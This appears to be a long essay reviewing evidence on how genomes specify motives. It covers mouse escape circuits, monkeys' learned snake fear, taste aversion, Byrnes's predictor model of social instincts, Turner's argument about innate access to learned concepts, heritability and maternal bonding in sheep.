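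| Contrast of the disc | Deer mice that fled | Oldfield mice that fled |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Oldfield mice and deer mice both tend to freeze when a threat is faint and run when it is strong, but oldfield mice need a threat about twice as intense before they run. Oldfield mice live in open fields, where a running mouse is easy to see, while the deer mice studied live in dense vegetation. Baier and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have favoured different thresholds for this reason. A third species, the white-footed mouse, responds to threats much like the deer mouse, so the higher threshold probably evolved in the ancestors of oldfield mice.

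The difference between the species appeared in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, one step after the superior colliculus, which responded similarly to the disc in both species. The eye was unlikely to be the source, because a threatening sound also made 12 of 24 deer mice flee, but only one of 19 oldfield mice. In deer mice, activity in the dorsal periaqueductal grey rose and fell with running speed, but in oldfield mice it had little to do with running. When the researchers stimulated the region with light, deer mice tended to speed up and oldfield mice tended to slow down. When they quietened it with a drug, deer mice fled as late as oldfield mice normally do.

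Both species could still run away when the region was quietened, so at least one other pathway must be able to trigger escape. Baier and colleagues suspect that, in oldfield mice, inhibition has become stronger on the cells that start a run. That would fit the brake Stempel and colleagues found, but nobody has yet identified the genes or molecules responsible.

By the earlier figures, specifying a stronger connection between two cell types would take about 28 bits, enough to pick out the two types and the new strength. In VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts*, an announcement from one of the institutes involved, the biologist Hopi Hoekstra comments that natural selection often adjusts existing circuits instead of building new ones. The burrowing experiments suggested the same, but they involved the shape of a tunnel. The difference here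 is in how readily a threat makes an animal run, which is closer to a difference in motive.

### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes

Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory generally aren't afraid of snakes, although snakes have endangered primates for tens of millions of years and seem like a good candidate for another innate detector. The monkeys become afraid, often within a few sessions, if they watch another monkey panic at the sight of a snake. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* summarises an early experiment in which five of six monkeys learned the fear this way.

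Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys learn to fear other things as easily as snakes. They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the film so that the same terrified monkeys seemed to be looking at either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys with no experience of snakes or flowers each watched one version over 12 sessions.

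Before and after the films, each monkey had to reach over toy snakes or silk flowers to get food. Before the films, both groups reached quickly. Afterward, the monkeys in the snake group took much longer and showed more distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. The flower group reached as calmly as before, even though it had watched exactly the same display of fear.

In a second experiment, each of 20 monkeys watched film of a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Those that saw another monkey react fearfully to the crocodile and calmly to the rabbit learned to fear the crocodile. Those that saw the reverse learned to fear neither toy, so seeing a frightened monkey did not by itself make them fear the crocodile. In earlier work, monkeys had learned that flowers on film signaled food about as quickly as they learned the same about snakes, so flowers weren't hard for them to learn about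 in general.

It isn't clear what the monkeys recognise. The toys didn't slither, smell or make a sound, so none of those features can explain the result, and Cook and Mineka left open whether primates inherit something like a stored picture of a snake. They also admitted that there is little direct evidence of crocodiles hunting rhesus monkeys. Another possible weakness in the design is that all the frightened performances came from monkeys looking at snakes, and the monkeys' movements may have seemed more natural beside a toy reptile than beside a flower.

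Human toddlers may be less selective. In a 2008 experiment by Dubi, Rapee, Emerton and Schniering, toddlers avoided a rubber flower or mushroom, as well as a rubber snake or spider, after their mothers reacted negatively to the toys.

The monkeys' fear also depends on what they see first. According to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, monkeys that first watched a calm companion with a snake later learned little or no fear from a frightened one. A young monkey in a calm troop could therefore inherit the readiness to learn this fear and never develop it.

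### Attention without fear in human infants

Adults are poor subjects for testing whether the fear of snakes or spiders is innate, because they have heard about both animals all their lives. Psychologists have therefore tested babies instead. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* (Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed earlier studies and added two new ones that measured how much babies' pupils widened when they saw photographs. The table lists the main findings.

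| What researchers measured | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | From 5 months | Babies look longer at spiders, and notice ancient threats faster, than harmless things |
| Heart rate and startle, with sounds | 9 months | Slower heart rate and stronger startle for hissing snakes, fire and angry voices |
| Heart rate and startle, with films | 6 to 9 months | Slower heart rate when a snake appeared with a fearful voice than with a happy one, but weaker startle for snakes than for elephants |
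| Pupils, spiders or flowers | 6 months | Widened by 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers |
| Pupils, snakes or fish, same babies | 6 months | Widened by 0.16 mm for both |
| Pupils, snakes or fish, separate groups | 6 months | Widened by 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish |

The looking studies and the slowing heart rate show attention. The weaker startle for snakes is the opposite of what we would expect from fear. Wider pupils indicate arousal, which can be pleasant. In one study that Hoehl and colleagues cite, seven-month-olds' pupils widened more for happy faces than for fearful ones. The spider result is fairly clear, but it comes from only 16 babies. The snake result appeared only when one group of babies saw snakes and another saw fish, and it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

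Denzer (2018), in a commentary on *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, disputed both the link between pupil size and fear and the assumption that spiders and snakes threatened early humans. According to Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, the psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph want a stricter test that would count a reaction as fear only if it includes a negative emotion and at least one other response, such as avoidance, and grows as the threat grows. None of the studies in the table passes that test.

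These results fit a weak version of the theory in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001), which proposed an evolved "fear module" centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. In this account, ancient threats activate the module preferentially and automatically, with little conscious control. Babies do seem to notice snakes and spiders readily. That would make a fear of them easier to learn later, but a module that makes fears easy to learn is different from a fear itself.

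If babies don't start out afraid, their parents' influence may explain only part of the fear they develop later. *From words to worries* compared how parents and young children from different cultures talk about animals. Parents who spoke more negatively about snakes, spiders, lizards or turtles had children who did the same. But parents' own fear correlated with their children's fear only for lizards.

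Experience in later life can also change the fear. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* reports a survey of Igbo people in Nigeria in which those who met snakes more often feared them less. This could be because people who fear snakes avoid the places where snakes live. Still, human fear of snakes looks much more dependent on circumstances than a mouse's flight from a shadow.

### Bitter tastes, nausea and contamination

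At least one component of disgust works from birth. In the 1970s, the physiologist Jacob Steiner put drops of different flavours on the tongues of newborn babies. Sweet drops made them suck and relax their faces, while bitter drops made them gape and push the liquid out. Babies born without most of the forebrain made similar faces, so the brainstem seems to be enough to produce them. The reflex is useful because many plant poisons are bitter. But it responds to bitterness rather than to poison itself, and many adults learn to enjoy harmless bitter drinks such as coffee.

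Rats also learn disgust for particular flavours, and they do so selectively. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they drank. They then made some rats ill and gave others shocks. Garcia (1981) recalls that the shocked rats avoided "bright, noisy water" but not sweet water, while the sick rats did the reverse. Several journals rejected the paper, so he and his colleagues ran another version with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shocked rats learned to avoid pellets by size, and sick rats learned to avoid them by taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied.

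The rats could evidently taste the water and see the light in both conditions, so the difference was in which cue they connected with which punishment. This makes sense in the wild, where bad food causes nausea and a bite or a blow usually comes from something an animal can see or hear. Rats can connect a taste with an illness that starts four to six hours later, a delay too long for most other kinds of learning.

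Very few bits are enough to describe such a bias. Two kinds of cue and two kinds of punishment make four possible links, and a list marking each link as easy or hard takes four bits:

| | Illness | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | easy | hard |
| Light and noise | hard | easy |

Building this into a brain would take more than four bits, because development also has to make the right connections and allow for the long delay. But the same small table applies to every flavour a rat may meet, including ones no ancestor tasted, so the genome doesn't have to contain a list of poisons. The rat sometimes makes mistakes, though. If it catches an infection shortly after eating a harmless new food, it will probably avoid that food.

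Contamination disgust, the feeling that a drink is ruined because a cockroach has been in it, develops much later. In a 1980s experiment, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues offered toddlers realistic imitation dog faeces made from peanut butter and smelly cheese, and most of those under two put it in their mouths. Rozin and April Fallon found that American children younger than about seven would usually accept a drink after something disgusting had been removed from it. Michael Siegal and David Share later found signs of contamination sensitivity in preschool children by asking simpler questions, so the age depends partly on the test. Either way, a child has to understand that something invisible can remain in a clean-looking glass, which is a learned concept.

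Cultures also differ in what they treat as contaminating. Many people in Thailand and Mexico enjoy eating insects that would make a British diner reject a whole plate of food if one were found on it. Traditional Hindu caste rules treat some food as polluted because of who cooked it. Adults in most societies are disgusted by some kind of contamination, but the genome can't specify the full list of things that disgust them.

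### Finished fears and readiness to learn

The examples differ a great deal in precision, and a high score on one measure often comes with a low score on another.

| Case | Reliability across individuals | Specificity of the target | Robustness in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse's escape from a shadow | High in adults, though some freeze | High for the visual cue, low for real predators | High: the usual laboratory strain still flees after about a century in cages |
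| Monkey's fear of snakes | High after watching a frightened monkey, low otherwise | Moderate, since it extends to crocodiles | Low, because calm companions can prevent it |
| Baby's interest in snakes and spiders | Uncertain, with small samples | Uncertain, especially for snakes | Unknown |
| Newborn's rejection of bitterness | High | High for the taste, moderate for poison | Moderate, because people learn to like some bitter foods |
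| Rat's taste aversion | High | High for taste as a cue, low for the true cause of illness | High, because it works with unfamiliar foods |
| Contamination disgust | High in adults, low in toddlers | Low until culture supplies the targets | The capacity persists, but its targets vary |

Only the mouse's escape and the newborn's reaction to bitterness are motives that require no experience of what to avoid. They are good evidence for the reply to the bandwidth argument, because the genome must have supplied both the target and the reaction to it. The deer-mouse study also shows that selection can adjust such a motive without rebuilding it. But the targets are just a pattern on the retina and a chemical on the tongue, so this evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that only complicated motives are hard for the genome to specify.

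Prepared learning can produce much more specific aversions, but only some of the information in them passes through the genome. A rat that refuses almond-flavoured water inherited a short rule about what to connect with nausea, and learned from experience to avoid almond in particular. The same may be true of sexual aversion between siblings, if it depends on growing up together.

This counts against Barnett and colleagues in one respect, because if a short rule can lead to a very specific motive, limited storage doesn't force motives to be coarse, provided the environment contains the missing information. But the result then depends on what the animal experiences, much as Pope argues about human values. For example, the laboratory monkeys had inherited a readiness to fear snakes but weren't afraid of them.

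Learning could have been the better solution for monkeys, because dangerous animals differ from place to place and older monkeys usually know which ones to avoid. The monkeys' reliance on learning therefore doesn't show that their genome had no room for a fully innate fear. Mice have one, and it may take very few bits to specify.

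## How fixed reward signals attach to learned concepts

A mouse's genome can wire it to flee looming shadows because every mouse has a retina in the same place. Many human motives have no such fixed starting point. In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would almost certainly feel ashamed, although the old, hard-wired circuits behind that feeling contain nothing that represents a scientist or professional respect.

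Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives a similar example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), part of his online series on brain-like AI. Rita, an acquaintance, makes a remark about politics that seems to imply she thinks you are stupid. Your understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in your cortex that depends on years of learning about Rita, politics and grammar. Somehow that pattern triggers an innate reaction, and you feel hurt. Byrnes treats this as a symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world.

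Byrnes doubts that people learn to want respect only because it brings practical benefits, since small children crave admiration even when nothing else seems to depend on it. He would also be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. These everyday observations are not experiments, but they make it plausible that the desire has an innate basis.

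Saying that the brain learns the connection between Rita's remark and the sting doesn't explain much, because learning requires some signal of when the brain has got things right, and that signal has to come from somewhere too.

### Concepts without a fixed address

Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't predict before training which parts of the network will hold it, or in what form. So the engineer can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are, a problem called information inaccessibility.

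Turner argues that the genome also can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and makes that person afraid. The cortex probably starts out with random connections, and even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, so a child's concept of death could end up in any of a vast number of sets of neurons. Turner says the same about circuits that would detect thoughts of cheating on a partner or the belief that somebody has higher status.

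Turner accepts that genes help to build the whole brain, including its concepts. Similarly, an engineer helps to produce an AI's concept of a tree by writing the training code and choosing the data, but can't say where the concept will be. Turner also accepts innate circuits that start from the senses. For example, a detector for cute faces could connect to the output cells of the retina, which are in a predictable place.

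A genome could specify a circuit that connects to a learned concept if the concept formed in a predictable place. The visual cortex learns to detect edges first, then shapes, and the concept of a person might always form at roughly the same position relative to those areas. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place and blind people would lack whatever concern for others depended on it. He takes it that they don't, and concludes that the circuit probably doesn't exist. This is a good argument against circuits that use visual areas as landmarks, but, as he admits, a genome might specify some other way to locate the concept.

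He thinks at least one of three things must be true:

1. Information inaccessibility is a problem that AI developers can overcome, and the genome has overcome it.
2. The genome overcomes it in some way that AI developers can't copy.
3. The genome can't directly address most of the interesting things that go on in a human mind.

Turner favours the third. He put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later cut it to 3%. He acknowledges that it is then puzzling why nearly everybody cares about other people, if no innate circuit can detect thoughts about them.

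### A predictor with a fixed output

Byrnes's answer depends on how the brain's two subsystems work together. In *Two subsystems* (2026), an earlier part of the same series, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to the learning subsystem, which begins life producing useless output and improves with experience. The steering subsystem makes up the rest.

Each subsystem has its own way of processing the senses. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent growing dark blobs, but which neurons will do so can't be predicted. The genome therefore can't specify a connection from those neurons to an escape circuit, so the circuit relies on a separate detector in the superior colliculus. But the cortex can learn patterns that are far too specific for any genome to contain, such as the smell of one particular tree.

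Byrnes proposes that the two subsystems are linked by circuits he calls Thought Assessors. They are predictors, and he expects to find them mainly in and around the striatum. *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2024) describes the simplest kind, which learns to predict a signal that will arrive a fraction of a second later. The process goes like this:

1. A crude innate cue makes the steering subsystem produce a reaction, such as a flinch.
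2. A predictor for that reaction receives connections from a large number of neurons in the learning subsystem, some of which happen to be active just before the flinch.
3. If the predictor failed to expect the flinch, the connections from the active neurons become stronger. If it expected a flinch that didn't come, they become weaker.
4. The predictor's output goes back to the steering subsystem. Once the prediction is strong enough, it can set off the flinch without the original cue.

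This gets around the problem of unpredictable addresses because only the predictor's output needs a fixed location. The genome can specify which reaction to predict and where the output goes. Useful inputs can come from anywhere in the cortex, and the predictor learns which ones to use.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One would estimate how good or bad a thought is overall, and others would predict specific reactions such as goosebumps, crying or running away.

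### A worked example

Suppose that a child flinches by instinct at a harsh, loud voice. The child has also learned two concepts, "the teacher is frowning" and "I am in the classroom". To keep the arithmetic short, the predictor has only these two inputs. Let $x_F$ be 1 when the child notices a frown and 0 otherwise, and let $x_C$ do the same for the classroom. The prediction is

$$p = w_F x_F + w_C x_C$$

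where $w_F$ and $w_C$ are the strengths of the two connections, both starting at zero. Let $s$ be 1 if the flinch circuit fires and 0 if it doesn't. After each trial, each weight changes according to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + 0.5\, x_i\,(s - p)$$

On odd-numbered trials the teacher frowns and then shouts. On even-numbered trials the child is in the classroom and nothing happens.

| Trial | Active concepts | Shout? | Prediction | Error | Frown weight afterwards | Classroom weight afterwards |
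|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frown, classroom | Yes | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Classroom | No | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Frown, classroom | Yes | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Classroom | No | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Frown, classroom | Yes | 0.81 | +0.19 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | Classroom | No | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 7 | Frown, classroom | Yes | 0.86 | +0.14 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
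| 8 | Classroom | No | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

After the first trial, the predictor gives the frown and the classroom equal weight. By the eighth, nearly all the weight is on the frown. If a prediction above 0.6 triggers a flinch, the child will now flinch when the teacher frowns in the street, where nobody has ever shouted. The genome supplied the predictor, the learning rule and the reaction to loud voices, but nothing about frowns or teachers.

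This example uses gradient descent on the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(s-p)^2$, which gives each connection its own correction. If brains work even roughly like this, they too can use an error signal that carries very little information to make detailed adjustments to what triggers a motive.

The example also shows how the process can go wrong. Suppose the teacher wears a green jumper whenever he frowns and at no other time. The jumper and the frown would then have equal weights, because the predictor cannot distinguish them. The predictor learns whatever accompanies the cue in that child's experience, which may not be what made the reaction useful to the child's ancestors.

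What happens after the frown in the street depends on the steering subsystem. If it follows the prediction and produces a flinch, $s$ is 1 and the frown's weight rises slightly. If it overrules the prediction, $s$ is 0 and the weight drops from 0.79 to 0.39, too low to trigger another flinch. A brain therefore needs some rule for when to follow a prediction and when to overrule it.

Byrnes sketches how a small child might stop fearing a particular stranger. Simple detectors in the child's brainstem register an unfamiliar adult, which produces fear by default, and the predictors learn to expect fear when that person appears. If the stranger stays for a while, plays nicely and does no harm, other brainstem circuits end the fear, and the predictors learn to expect a relaxed state instead. On the next visit the detectors still register an adult, but the steering subsystem follows the prediction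 and the child stays calm. Byrnes offers this sketch as practice in thinking about the algorithm, and he isn't sure that children's brains work this way.

### From flinching to shame

Unlike being shouted at, being held in contempt has no obvious sensory cue; Rita, for example, may never raise her voice. For cases like hers, Byrnes adds a mechanism he calls "transient empathetic simulation".

Over the years, a predictor for cringing learns to respond when you think "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons, so it produces a weaker version of the same signal. In a linear predictor like the one above, if all ten neurons behind the first thought had equal weights and four of them were also active in the second, the signal would be 40% as strong. The steering subsystem now has a sign that somebody else is feeling something,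 in a form an innate circuit can use.

This resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion that empathy takes few bits to add to a brain that already imagines other people's feelings. But Byrnes thinks the result can also be unkind. A very simple circuit for envy could produce a bad feeling whenever the simulation indicates that someone else is happy and you aren't. Another circuit could produce the desire to be liked by combining the simulated feeling with a signal of how much you like or admire the person whose feeling is being simulated. That might explain why criticism from an admired scientist hurts more than a stranger's.

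Byrnes's reasons for believing in this mechanism are fairly weak. It fits his own experience of feeling proudest when he imagines a friend being impressed. It would also arise automatically if the rest of his model were right, and he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) presents his later, more detailed version, which is also a hypothesis. Marblestone, who likes the theory, describes it as "far from validated in its details".

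Marblestone thinks laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Byrnes's account begins with a circuit in the hypothalamus that responds to slight signs of danger when the animal is otherwise safe, as when a friend tickles it. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A baby laughs at peekaboo, and its predictors learn which situations come before laughter. Years later, the same person laughs at an awkward remark in a meeting. The early steps have some experimental support, but the path from tickling to awkward remarks is conjecture.

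### Evidence that such machinery can work

A computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012), described in Asterisk, shows that a system can learn a much richer concept from a crude cue. Hands are hard to recognise because they change shape so much. The model begins with an innate detector for "mover" events, in which one thing makes another move. In a baby's surroundings, the mover is usually somebody's hand. The model labels these movers as hands and learns what hands look like. It then uses the hands to learn to tell where people are looking, assuming that people tend to look towards hands. This second step also requires an innate face detector to direct attention to the eyes.

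The genome would need to encode only detectors for movers and faces for a baby to learn to recognise a hand at rest and follow another person's gaze. This is evidence that a learning system can work this way, but not that babies' brains do. A hand is also much easier to detect than contempt, and learning to recognise something is different from learning to care about it.

Songbirds provide evidence about reward in living animals. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond according to how closely each note matches the tutor's. The tutor's particular song can't be in the pupil's genome, so the reward must depend on something the bird has learned. The signal corrects mistakes when the bird practises alone, but weakens when the bird sings to a potential mate.

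Fruit flies have something like Byrnes's set of many predictors. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, and each kind signals to a different part of the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning associations. We would expect this wiring if separate teaching signals trained separate predictors, although other arrangements could produce it too.

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of one metal lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth, while another lever meant sugar water. The rats hated the salt and learned to keep away from its lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of sodium, a condition these rats had never been in before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats had not yet tasted salt in this new state, but they went straight to the lever and sniffed and nibbled it much as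 they did the sugar lever.

If the rats had learned only that the lever was bad, they should have kept away, because they had no new experience to teach them otherwise. They must have learned that the lever meant salt. Rats have an innate appetite for salt when they lack sodium, and somehow that appetite immediately applied to a lever that their genomes could not have specified. Byrnes's model can explain this if one predictor predicts the taste of salt and the steering subsystem sets the value of salt according to the state of the body. A single predictor of "good" or "bad" couldn't explain the rats' behavior.

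The rats may instead have imagined the taste in their cortex and reacted to that. Either way, an innate motive changed how they responded to a learned signal, without any retraining. But a lever is much more concrete than a concept such as death, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same mechanism works for abstract concepts.

### Two replies to Turner

A later reviewer of Turner's essay argued that it had missed an obvious way for the genome to influence learned concepts. Control circuits existed long before the cortex, and the reviewer thinks evolution tied the cortex to them through signals about the state of the body. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old fear reactions, and the cortex learns to predict and avoid those states. On this view, concepts that matter for survival become connected to these circuits by default. Turner expected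 some of this, but he asked for evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts.

The disagreement is partly about the word "access". The reviewer's mechanism is close to Byrnes's, but it uses a racing heart where his uses a loud voice. No innate circuit detects the concept of a weapon. The concept comes to evoke fear because it predicts fear, and it might not evoke fear in a person whose experience never linked the two. This is compatible with Turner's third option, which concerns only direct access. But it makes his puzzle much less puzzling, because nearly everybody could come to care about other people without a circuit that detects the concept of a person.

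It also fits his example of blindness. A predictor can take its inputs from wherever the concept of a person forms, including a cortex that vision has never shaped. But the innate cues would have to include more than the sight of a face, or people born blind would have nothing to start the learning. Byrnes assumes that the brainstem detects other people by sound and smell as well as sight.

In the discussion of Turner's essay, another reader suggested that the genome could pick out a concept with a few stored examples. If it encoded, say, ten rough pictures of trees, a search of the mature brain could find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten and connect it to a reward. The reader didn't believe that genomes contain pictures, but thought they might contain other constraints on a concept. For death, the constraints could be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless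 sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything.

A rough calculation suggests that such a description could be short. Suppose that a person has a million concepts and that each yes-or-no test rules out half of those remaining. The number of tests needed to find the right one is

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$$

Each test would need its own description, so the total would be more than 20 bits, but it might still be small compared with a genome. Some machinery would also have to run the tests on a finished brain, compare the results and grow the right connection, and nobody has found anything that does this. Turner thinks such schemes can work in theory but are unlikely to work in practice, and he had already allowed for them in his estimate of a few percent.

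Fear of death isn't a very good test case, because it could be widespread without being innate. Children often have to learn from adults that death is permanent and bad, which would be odd if an innate circuit were set up to respond to the concept. A person who cares about friends, food and plans can also work out that dying would mean losing all of them.

### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that Turner's argument proves too much. The genome has no access to a finished spine or heart either, yet it builds both. Selection only has to favour genes that produce a better heart, and Miller sees no reason why the same shouldn't apply to a fear of death.

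Selection can favour people who avoid dying, as Turner agrees, but he and Miller disagree about how development produces that avoidance. Chemical signals in the embryo specify the position of heart cells, so the genome can attach instructions to that position. A concept gets a position only through experience, so some indirect process has to connect it to a motive, and Miller's comparison doesn't show what that process is.

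Miller's main evidence comes from twin studies. He cites an analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, in which genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation on average. Political values are about 40% heritable, and researchers have also found genetic influences on religiosity, moral intuitions and vegetarianism. Heritability often rises as children grow up. Miller would expect it to fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards at birth and experience shaped everything else.

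Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences:

$$\text{heritability} = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

Here $V_P$ is the total variation in a trait within some population, and $V_G$ is the part due to genetic variation. Byrnes's essay *Heritability* uses the number of arms as an example. Genes are the reason people have two arms, but nearly all the variation comes from accidents, so the number of arms has low heritability. If everybody had exactly the same motive, $V_P$ would be zero and the motive's heritability would be undefined, however much genes contributed to it.

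The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* also holds that methods for estimating heritability provide no information about what causes a trait to develop in an individual. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, go further, calling heritability one of the most misleading terms in the history of science and arguing that it has hardly any value for understanding human traits. That seems too harsh, because heritability is useful for predicting differences between people, but it doesn't show how a shared motive connects to a concept.

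Even where people do differ, a value can be heritable without a gene that specifies it. Byrnes quotes an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that mistreats red-haired children. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low test scores, though they have nothing to do with intelligence. In a less extreme case, genes might make one person's threat reactions stronger than another's. Predictors trained on those reactions would attach them to different ideas, and the two people could end up with different politics even though neither genome contains anything about politics.

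This could also explain why heritability rises with age. Children know only the ideas available at home, while adults have encountered many more and have had time to settle on those that suit their innate reactions.

Miller's evidence counts against the idea that upbringing determines values. In many twin and adoption studies, growing up in the same household makes little difference to adult personality. A theory in which experience supplies the content of motives can accommodate this finding if the necessary experience is available in nearly every home. Children everywhere see hands, hear angry voices and notice when somebody ignores them, and twin studies can't detect the effect of an experience that everybody has.

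### What the genome supplies and what the world supplies

In Byrnes's model, the genome supplies a kind of pointer, made up of the innate cue, the reaction, and a predictor that connects to both. Experience supplies most of the content. The made-up drive in the earlier estimate took about 164 bits, and a pointer might need something similar. Suppose that a predictor has 10,000 inputs and that each connection can take one of eight strengths, which is three bits:

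$$10{,}000 \times 3 = 30{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The learned part would then hold about 180 times as much information as the inherited part, not counting the concepts themselves. These figures are illustrative, but the ratio could easily be larger. The innate cues and reactions belong to the steering subsystem, which also has most of the brain's variety of cell types.

A short innate pointer can lead to a very specific motive, as a rat's rule for connecting tastes with nausea does. A genome can't encode a concept like "Rita's good opinion", but a person can come to want precisely that. The process is indirect, but it can be very reliable if people's surroundings are alike in the ways that matter.

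The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued since the 1980s that genomes leave out whatever the environment reliably provides. A genome needn't encode much about gravity, for example, because every child will see things fall. Selection can save storage this way only if the regularity persists. In the worked example, suppose learning is slow enough that single trials matter little. If shouting follows 90% of frowns at one school, the frown's weight will settle near 0.9, and the child will flinch at frowns. At a school where shouting follows only 30% of frowns, the weight will settle near 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the same genome won't produce the motive.

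The ethologist Konrad Lorenz regarded a chick's pecking as innate. In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman disagreed, citing research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced pecking back to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman complained that calling a behaviour innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops. Turner gives this dispute as part of his reason for lowering his estimate to 3%. But it also means that a motive can appear in nearly every member of a species, and look entirely innate, while depending on reliable features of the environment that an experimenter could change. Imprinting, in which a gosling learns whom to follow, depends on the environment more obviously.

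Relying on experience also has drawbacks. A young songbird that never hears a tutor grows up singing an abnormal song. An animal that has to learn which shadows are dangerous may die before it learns, so Byrnes expects innate circuits to produce the whole response without learning when an animal needs it from birth or one mistake could be fatal.

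## Parental care and attachment

A ewe has only a few hours after giving birth to learn which lamb is hers. Lambs can soon walk and mix with the rest of the flock, and a ewe that fed every hungry lamb would have too little milk for her own. She suckles her own lamb and butts the others away. Her genes can't specify that lamb, which may look much like hundreds of others, so they make her ready to learn during those first hours, when the lamb in front of her is almost certainly her own.

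### How a ewe bonds with her lamb

Ewes dislike the smell of amniotic fluid during pregnancy, but around the time of birth they suddenly find it very attractive. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved*, a review of smell in hoofed animals, describes experiments in which new mothers preferred a model lamb smeared with the fluid to a clean one. When researchers washed real newborns, the mothers often failed to care for them normally, especially if the lamb was their first. Destroying the smell-sensitive lining of the nose removed the dislike and most of the attraction.

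According to *Mother-young relationships in sheep*, the rise in oestrogen before birth and the stretching of the birth canal during birth together make the ewe's brain release oxytocin, a hormone that starts maternal care. Kendrick and Keverne (1991), in *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, separated these two triggers by giving hormones to ewes without ovaries. Two days of oestrogen made the ewes neither more maternal nor less aggressive towards lambs. When the researchers added five minutes of mechanical stimulation, ewes that had been mothers began making the low-pitched bleats that mothers use with their young.

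The same triggers also start the learning, as *Maternal responsiveness and maternal selectivity in domestic sheep and goats* (2007) reports. A ewe can recognise her lamb by smell about four hours after birth and from a distance after about twelve, according to *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare*. The bond doesn't seem to depend on feeding the lamb. In *Preventing physical interactions between parturient ewes and their neonate*, Otal, Lévy and colleagues (2009) found that preventing nursing alone did no harm, but that ewes needed to lick or touch their lambs.

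In 1992, Keith Kendrick, Frédéric Lévy and Barry Keverne recorded the activity of cells in the olfactory bulb of ewes, where the brain first processes smells. Before the ewes gave birth, the cells responded mainly to the smell of food. Afterwards, many responded to the smell of lambs, and some responded differently to the ewe's own lamb than to others.

If a shepherd takes the lamb away at birth, the ewe's readiness to bond fades within about twelve hours. But Keverne and his colleagues found in 1983 that repeating the stimulation of birth by hand could lead a ewe that had already bonded with her own lamb to accept a strange one. So birth seems to start the period in which a ewe can learn to accept a lamb.

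The ewe inherits her responses to oestrogen and to the stretching of the birth canal, her attraction to amniotic fluid, and a tendency to reject lambs with unfamiliar smells. She has to learn the smell of her own lamb. Picking one lamb out of a flock of 500 takes

$$\log_2 500 \approx 9 \text{ bits}$$

Those nine bits come from the timing, so none of them has to pass through the genome. The lamb a ewe licks just after giving birth is nearly always hers. In Byrnes's predictor model, repeated experience gradually links a learned concept to an innate reaction, but a ewe needs only one meeting at the right time.

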